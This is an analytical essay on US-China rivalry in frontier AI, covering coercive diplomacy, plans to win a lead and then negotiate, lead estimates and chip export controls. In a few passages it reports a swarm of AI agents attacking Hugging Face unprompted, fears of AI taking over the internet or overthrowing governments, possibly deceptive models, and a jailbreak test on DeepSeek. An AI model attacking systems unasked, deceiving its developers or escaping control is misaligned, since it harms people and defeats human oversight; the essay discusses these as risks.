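# Coercive diplomacy and racing between rival states in AI development

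## The rivals, the technology and the vocabulary of coercion

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some American policymakers and AI executives believe that if the United States gets far enough ahead, China will accept limits on the technology that it would otherwise refuse. Critics expect that a Chinese government that saw itself losing would instead spend more, take more risks with safety and perhaps try to sabotage the American effort. For example, if American companies had a two-year lead and Washington proposed a joint ceiling on the training of new models, Beijing might negotiate or it might speed up.

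The two years in this example are the American lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match the leader's current capabilities. The literature centres on the United States and China because no other state is close to them. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in 2024 the United States had forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. By May 2025 the United States and China together held about 90 percent of the world's measured chip clusters for AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the count of models at 50 for the United States and 30 for China, according to the digest that accompanies Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union all hope for an advantage somewhere in the supply chain. Segal doubts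 that they can catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, chips and capital.

### Threats, offers and races

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War, much of it from the economist Thomas Schelling. Deterrence is the use of threats to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done. The standard case is NATO's threat to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival do something, or stop something it is already doing. A recent example is China's treatment of Norway after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned activist Liu Xiaobo. Beijing put informal sanctions on Norwegian salmon and refused high-level meetings. *Coercive Deterrence* (Tracy, 2025) reports that the Norwegian government declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014 and promised in 2017 not to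 support actions that undermine China's core interests. Tracy credits the pressure with these concessions. This is plausible, but the concessions took seven years, and Beijing was seeking deference from a small country on a few political questions.

A threat meant to keep China from launching an AI-assisted cyberattack is deterrence, while a threat meant to make it halt its companies' ongoing training of larger models is compellence. Schelling thought that compellence, unlike deterrence, needed a deadline: "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes."

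Coercive diplomacy is compellence by threats, limited pressure and offers, meant to succeed without war. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration put a naval blockade around Cuba, signaled to Moscow that stronger action could follow, and offered not to invade the island if the Soviet missiles left. The offer was an assurance, a believable promise that the pressure will stop and no new demands will follow if the rival complies. The political scientist Alexander George, who did most to develop the idea of coercive diplomacy, treated it (in Tracy's summary) as a response to an opponent's encroachment or aggression. On that strict reading, an American demand that China limit its AI would not qualify, since training a model does not encroach on another state's territory. The AI strategy fits only the broader sense, in which the coercer may also demand restraint from a rival that has not attacked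 anyone. Such a demand is harder to justify to the rival, and probably to third countries.

In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. One possible cause is a security dilemma, in which a state's steps to protect itself make a rival less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. For instance, a missile shield over one country's cities may look to other countries like preparation for a first strike. An arms race can also start because one state simply wants to dominate. Which kind the AI race is matters to the opening question, because assurance can calm a frightened rival but does little to change one bent on supremacy. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that as of early 2025 the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on seeking dominance through AI and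 seemed interested mainly in specific applications. In that case, an American crash programme intended as a response to a race might start one.

The largest gain discussed in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. There is no clear historical example. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fell short, since the Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will.

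A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no need to negotiate, because it would not need China's agreement to anything. Coercive diplomacy therefore depends on a smaller lead, large enough to improve America's bargaining position but too small to let it dictate terms. It is far from clear whether Beijing could tell these two kinds of lead apart while the gap was still growing.

### What makes pressure coercive

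Coercive diplomacy needs a demand, and a way for the target to end the pressure by meeting it. Ordinary competition has neither. When OpenAI releases a better model than the Chinese company DeepSeek, it may take customers away, but it demands nothing of DeepSeek. Sanctions meant only to weaken a rival also lack a demand. If Washington withholds advanced chips just to slow Chinese AI down, and would continue whatever Beijing did, Beijing gains nothing by giving way. A coerced state, as Tracy notes, may still decide to accept the risk and the pain. War removes the target's choice, since a strike can destroy a data centre without the owner's consent.

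The same measure can move between these categories. A chip restriction becomes coercive diplomacy when Washington says what would lift it, and stops being so if Beijing concludes that nothing would. Similarly, a lead in AI is by itself only a matter of competition, and gives Washington leverage only where refusing an American offer would leave China worse off than accepting it.

### An unusual instrument of coercion

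The president commanded the navy that blockaded Cuba, but private companies build frontier AI, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the American side. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The government does have some means of control. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, and the company switched it off for everyone. But cutting off access is easier than setting the pace of research, and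 the credibility of an American promise to slow down would depend on how well Washington could control several rich companies. Segal judges that the Communist Party is in command in China, even where its interests diverge from those of the technology companies.

AI also has both civilian and military uses. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast it with nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors checking the military side would also have to look into a country's commercial secrets. This overlap also makes a coercer's demand harder to accept, because a state that accepts a ceiling on AI may be giving up growth, medicine and software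 along with weapons, whereas one that gives up some missiles still has its economy.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model privately. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after such a release the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, and that users can remove the safeguards. A released model can't be given up under inspection, as a warhead can, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have saved. Open release also weakens the threat to withhold a capability, which works only until someone publishes a comparable model for free.

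Finally, the developers of frontier AI may not be able to control it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot stop. A race makes this more likely if it leads both sides to cut corners on safety. Mateusz adds that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation without being able to shift the balance of power reliably in its owner's favour. A state that threatens to build such a system is partly threatening itself. Fear of an accident could also lead Beijing to negotiate, but that motive does not depend on who is ahead.

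### How far behind China is in late 2026

Several organisations estimate the American lead in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates at which American and Chinese models reach a given level. A second Epoch AI analysis applies the index to open-weight and closed models regardless of country. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. The British institute looked only at cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, also covers only these capabilities.

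| Source | Comparison | Field | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models | General | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models | General | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Chinese against US models | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight against closed models | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
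| Barry | Open-weight against closed models | Cyber | GLM-5.3, second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI arrives at such a number by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimates the abilities from the results and then finds when the best American model had the ability the Chinese one has now. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is about eight months older. A lag of eight months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so the American model's odds were more than ten times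 as good.

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. In CAISI's testing, it scored 97 percent on a public set of competition mathematics, against 100 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 against 78. The Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found the same pattern across Chinese models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, as Hindustan Times reports. He thinks Chinese developers tailor their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. CAISI is an arm of one of the rivals, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that the widening gap it reports conflicts with the index of the independent firm Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly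 constant gap. That is a fair objection to the trend, but it hardly weakens CAISI's eight-month estimate, since CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and Tveit Ihle's private-test figure agrees with it.

On cyber tasks, AISI's measured gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten it had found through most of 2025, but the institute warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the newest closed models' recent jumps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave an early answer. In a simulated attack on a company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

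The percentage gap between two models' test scores is a poor guide to how many months one trails the other. Caixin Global reports a 2.7 percent difference between the top American and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October 2026 finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that DeepSeek's latest model was 3 percent behind Anthropic's on the LiveBench test. Yet in late November the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Two models can look nearly equal on one test because most of its questions are easy for both. Tom's Hardware also mentions a lag of up to nine months, but that is a projection based on tighter chip supply and new defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger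 one), not a measurement.

On tests that developers cannot easily prepare for, the Chinese lag is probably between six and ten months. Even this may understate the lag, because it compares public release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that the Chinese company Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months. The American companies very likely have better internal models than outsiders can test. This complicates coercion, because Beijing can respond only to the lead it believes exists.

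Washington also has not settled how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people there how far ahead the United States must be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. Qian argues that perceived threats shape the answer more than test results do. For instance, Americans point to China's electricity supply, though electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. If Qian is right, a growing lead would not necessarily bring an offer any closer.

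## The proposal to take a lead in AI and then negotiate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known version of the strategy in October 2024, in a short passage of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it. Amodei calls the plan an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The resulting lead, which could be temporary, would give the coalition "robust military superiority" to use as a threat. The coalition would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to every country that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme through which the United States gave other countries civilian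 nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the bargain. They would "give up competing with democracies" to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a harsher case four months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He found it strikingly plausible that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, by 2027. He expected its successors to give whoever had them first an overwhelming military advantage. He argued that a lead of a year or two, instead of a month or two, would also leave time to make these systems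 safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, the US government would offer to leave its adversaries' internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if they accepted rules on safety and non-proliferation. He expected them to agree because they would know they had lost. The lead he describes comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, so the United States would hardly need the deal, except to keep a desperate rival from attacking its AI projects.

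Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes one future the company wants and one it fears. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for the technology, and the United States gains "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper offers China little beyond a dialogue among experts on AI safety, and threatens mainly to exclude it from chips, American models and most of the world market. In the second future, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing makes up the gap by deploying them faster.

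By September 2026 Amodei wanted the lead mostly for a different purpose, to give democracies time to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them and could come to dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore asks Washington to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, as NDTV's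 *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This formula includes no offer to lift the controls if Beijing cooperates. China would gain a lower risk of disaster, but so would everyone else.

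### Five links

For the strategy to succeed, five things have to be true:

1. The United States and its allies can win a lead.
2. The lead lasts long enough to be useful.
3. They can turn it into pressure or reward.
4. China prefers their terms to racing or sabotage.
5. They keep their word after China has accepted.

Anthropic's paper is mostly about how to win the lead, and its case rests on the American advantage in compute. Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States can win the lead, but worries that Chinese spies could steal it from poorly guarded companies. The 2024 entente passage states how the lead would be won but does not elaborate.

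Arguments about how long a lead would last rely mostly on AI's growing ability to improve AI. In a post about DeepSeek in early 2025, Amodei suggested that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" and that America and its allies might then stay ahead for a long time. Murrell (2025), in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, quotes the passage and points out how much depends on the word "might". Anthropic argues that more compute lets researchers run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that better models then do more of the research themselves. This is a reasonable argument, but the same process would occur in China, later and on fewer chips, so whether the gap grows depends on how long China's chip shortage lasts.

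The texts are vague about how a lead in AI would put pressure on a rival. In his 2024 passage, Amodei relies on military superiority without explaining how better models would produce it. Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, calls the corresponding argument in the September essay an "incomplete link chain". One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Anthropic asserts that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, but gives no example of this. It also names no specific demand or deadline, and Schelling held that compellence needs both.

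The authors mostly assume that China would prefer the terms. Aschenbrenner does recognize that a losing rival might lash out, and he intends his deal to come in time to prevent it. Anthropic considers two ways China might respond to chip controls, building up its own chipmaking and finding methods that need less compute, and judges that neither is likely to cancel the American advantage. But the lead that Washington sees as a safety margin could give China a reason to act soon. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing became convinced that American companies were nearing AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

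Beijing's first public response to the September essay was hostile. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on "fearmongering" and an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This is weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a real offer, because Amodei has no authority to make one, and the same spokesman said that all parties should work together on AI. The terms of an offer probably matter more than the tone of this response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Unlike the entente, this proposal gives Beijing a way to end the pressure without giving up the competition.

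The leader's promise is the least developed part of the proposal. Aschenbrenner would have Washington guarantee non-interference, but by his own account the United States would then be strong enough to break the guarantee with few consequences. Amodei has made such a promise harder to believe. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this would have reason to doubt that compliance would end the pressure. The promise to share AI's benefits meets similar distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to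 everyone.

Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he regards as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, come closest to filling this gap. But his example of an evaluator, METR, is an American organisation, and Beijing would have to trust its findings. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would make the promise more credible, but democracies would lose much of the control that the entente was meant to give them.

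### Dominance, time and leverage

These authors want a lead for three purposes that conflict with one another. The first is dominance, the power to set terms for rivals for as long as the lead lasts. The second is time for developers to make their systems safe before a rival catches up. The third is leverage, which would bring the rival into a slowdown that binds both sides. The good future Anthropic describes includes all three, with democracies setting the rules, companies under less pressure to rush, and Beijing more willing to cooperate.

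A leader that wants time has to spend its lead. Suppose that the United States is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $f$ of its former pace, while China keeps going at that former pace. China catches up after

$$T = \frac{L}{1-f}$$

months. In that period the United States makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in $fT$ months, so it has delayed itself by $T - fT = L$ months. With a lead of eight months and half speed, China draws level after sixteen months, and American development is eight months later than it would have been. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but buys exactly the same delay.

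Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The present American lead, probably six to ten months, is too short to provide that. He would need either the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in its paper or for China to slow down too. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies rely on distilling American models as heavily as Anthropic claims, they would slow down when American companies did, and the same lead would provide more time.

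By the end of such a slowdown, the lead is gone, and so is any leverage that came from it. A government that wants leverage has to make its offer earlier, while it still has a lead to trade. Even then, if both countries slowed down equally, America would keep its lead, leaving China in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. A government that wants dominance has no reason to give up any of its lead, whether through a slowdown or in a negotiation. The claim that America must stay ahead in order to negotiate therefore raises the question of how much of its lead America would be willing to give up.

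### How Amodei's position moved

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale AI quickly. Two years later he wrote that "we must slow the pace" because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He defended his earlier opposition to a pause by arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, whereas they can learn a lot from current models.

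Amodei's view of China's role also changed. The entente would have isolated China until it gave up competing. In the September essay, quoted by KPBS, he wrote that pacing worldwide "will require cooperation with China". *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter by Falcucci in *The Straits Times*, mentions that he also invoked the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. The comparison is odd for a strategy of negotiating from a lead, because Washington and Moscow held those talks as rough equals.

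Amodei's views on a Chinese lead and on chip exports hardly changed. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an opinion piece he co-wrote for the Wall Street Journal in January 2025, called for strong export controls, and he was still defending them in November 2026. According to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his wish to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", now as "breathing room", and reports that he considers a global agreement on pace unlikely. His aim thus shifted from dominance towards gaining time, with a mutual slowdown as a distant hope, but his means of staying ahead remained largely the same.

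Amodei endorses Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei also rejects a pause, but thinks that a lead would allow some slowing.

Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that Amodei's emphasis on hostility makes the danger he fears more likely. This objection is another case of the security dilemma, and it is stronger against the 2024 plan than against the later one, because China has less to fear from a rival that uses its lead to slow down, though China would have to believe that this was the rival's purpose.

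### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either one reaches AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that if the West follows the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. AGI will then probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or align it, meaning to give it goals that match people's interests. An uncontrollable system would overthrow the American government and every other human centre of power, regardless of which country had built it.

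Much of *The Hopium Wars* defends the claim that AGI will come before control. Forecasts for AGI had shrunk from decades to years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained their models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things, which might produce deceptive AI. They also put far fewer resources into control than into capabilities. Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that any company claiming to have a plan it must hide from competitors is lying, because a company that lost the race would still be better off if the winner could control its system.

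Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that help them with specific goals. Each country would license these under national safety standards, as it already does with drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees comparable to those regulators require for jet engines, which must have a failure rate of less than 0.0001 percent per hour. Neither the United States nor China would need a lead in AI for this, because Tegmark expects both to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

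Tegmark notes that the advocates Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that such a takeover is possible and merely predict that they will keep control. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei argues that developers can change the chance of disaster. It depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risk very small with the right choices, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible.

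The advocates also argue that a large American lead makes the race safer, because less careful developers would build AGI if democracies held back. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Anthropic's paper reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. The paper adds that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models faster and with less testing.

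Those figures concern misuse and disclosure, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could control an AGI. The reply works against Tegmark only if American developers can keep control, and Amodei himself warns in his September essay that self-improving AI could advance beyond their ability to control it. Bauschard sees a contradiction because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of states when discussing China. The contradiction is only partial, because someone can fear both outcomes. The advocates can also fairly object that Tegmark mostly asserts, rather than shows, that China would follow America into a race, and that his plan needs both governments to restrain their companies before either has seen the other do it.

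A commenter on Tegmark's post argued that the real disagreement is over the relative risks of losing control of AI and of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely and permanent authoritarian rule very likely will accept a good deal of racing. Tegmark thinks loss of control is likely and argues that an authoritarian winner would lose power to its machines anyway.

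Amodei also has a theory of how a leading company can make its competitors safer, which he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and other companies then copy the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the benefit does not justify the acceleration. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top, and that the standards at the top are still woefully inadequate.

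### The commercial motive

The companies that warn of a Chinese lead also profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these warnings back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." According to the article, some of these people are sincere, while others want government contracts or looser regulation.

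The charge against Amodei is more specific, since he asks for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Karpf writes that Anthropic is winning the current race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while it advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's worries had not been strong enough to delay the share sale. He also finds the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors weak, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties.

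Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. It also let in evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do so, and in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, saying that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

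A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong, and a binding limit on the pace of development would hurt a leading company's business to some extent. Chip controls, however, hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though they also reduce Nvidia's sales. This overlap between policy and commercial interest would matter less if the authors had argued for every part of the strategy. But they argue most fully for winning the lead, the part that benefits their companies, and readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

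## Chip controls and the attempt to keep a lead

Export controls on chips are the part of the strategy that Washington has already put into practice. They work because very few companies can carry out each step of making an AI chip. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design the best ones, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor, and Chinese companies cannot yet make it at scale. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written as testimony for a Senate subcommittee, Anthropic's head of national security calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He says China has plenty of electricity and engineers,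 and meaningfully lags only on compute.

Washington can restrict sales by companies outside the United States because it claims the right to license foreign goods made with American technology. It also relies on allies, as when the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

The main controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that fell just under them. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist, as the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export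 Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A month later, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, but the second Trump administration never enforced it.

### From fewer chips to slower models

Training a given model takes a roughly fixed number of calculations, so a company with fewer chips has to wait longer or train a smaller model. It also has fewer chips left for experiments and for running the finished model for customers.

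A rough formula turns a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose that the compute behind the best American models grows by a factor $g$ each year, and that China has $1/r$ of America's compute and uses it equally well. China then reaches today's American level after

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. If compute grows fourfold a year, an 11-fold American advantage gives a lag of about 21 months. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. By the same formula, the lag of six to ten months that China probably has now corresponds to an advantage of only two- or threefold.

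The published figures for the advantage are much higher, but they measure different things. Anthropic cites an analysis of product roadmaps that forecasts Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The forecast covers only what two companies will make in a given year. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the American chips that China already has. Huawei's percentage could also fall while its output grew, if Nvidia's output grew faster.

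The 11-fold figure comes from a separate study that Anthropic cites, and it compares the compute available to each country's whole AI sector. It is an estimate of what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions, so it isn't evidence of what the existing controls have achieved. In a third comparison, Chhabra writes that the best American chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably make about a hundred times as many. He cites June 2025 congressional testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. Both officials were responsible for the controls, and their testimony is more than a year old.

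National chip totals are also a poor guide to what a country could put into a single model, because a government willing to pool its chips could use a large share of them for one training run. The country would then fall behind mainly in how many experiments it could run and how many companies and users it could supply.

### How Chinese companies get compute anyway

Smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China. Anthropic mentions federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He added that no single company could stop the smuggling, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article on Nvidia's shares.

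Estimates of the scale of smuggling differ widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7 percent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Based on the institute's figures for China's total compute, given below, that share equals about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be about a million chips. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the first, and it comes from a short summary of the firm's own data.

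Renting is the larger channel. Much of it was probably legal until November 2026, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* estimates that about 23 percent of China's AI compute is abroad and that three quarters of the remote access runs through Southeast Asia.

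Distillation is another way around the chip shortage. A company that copies a stronger model's answers can skip much of the failed experimentation and large-scale training that the stronger model required. Anthropic says that Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data pipelines. Chip controls can't stop companies from querying a model, but they limit how much a company can gain from the answers, since training on them also takes compute. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves, and Anthropic, as one of the companies being copied, has an interest in a high estimate.

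### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

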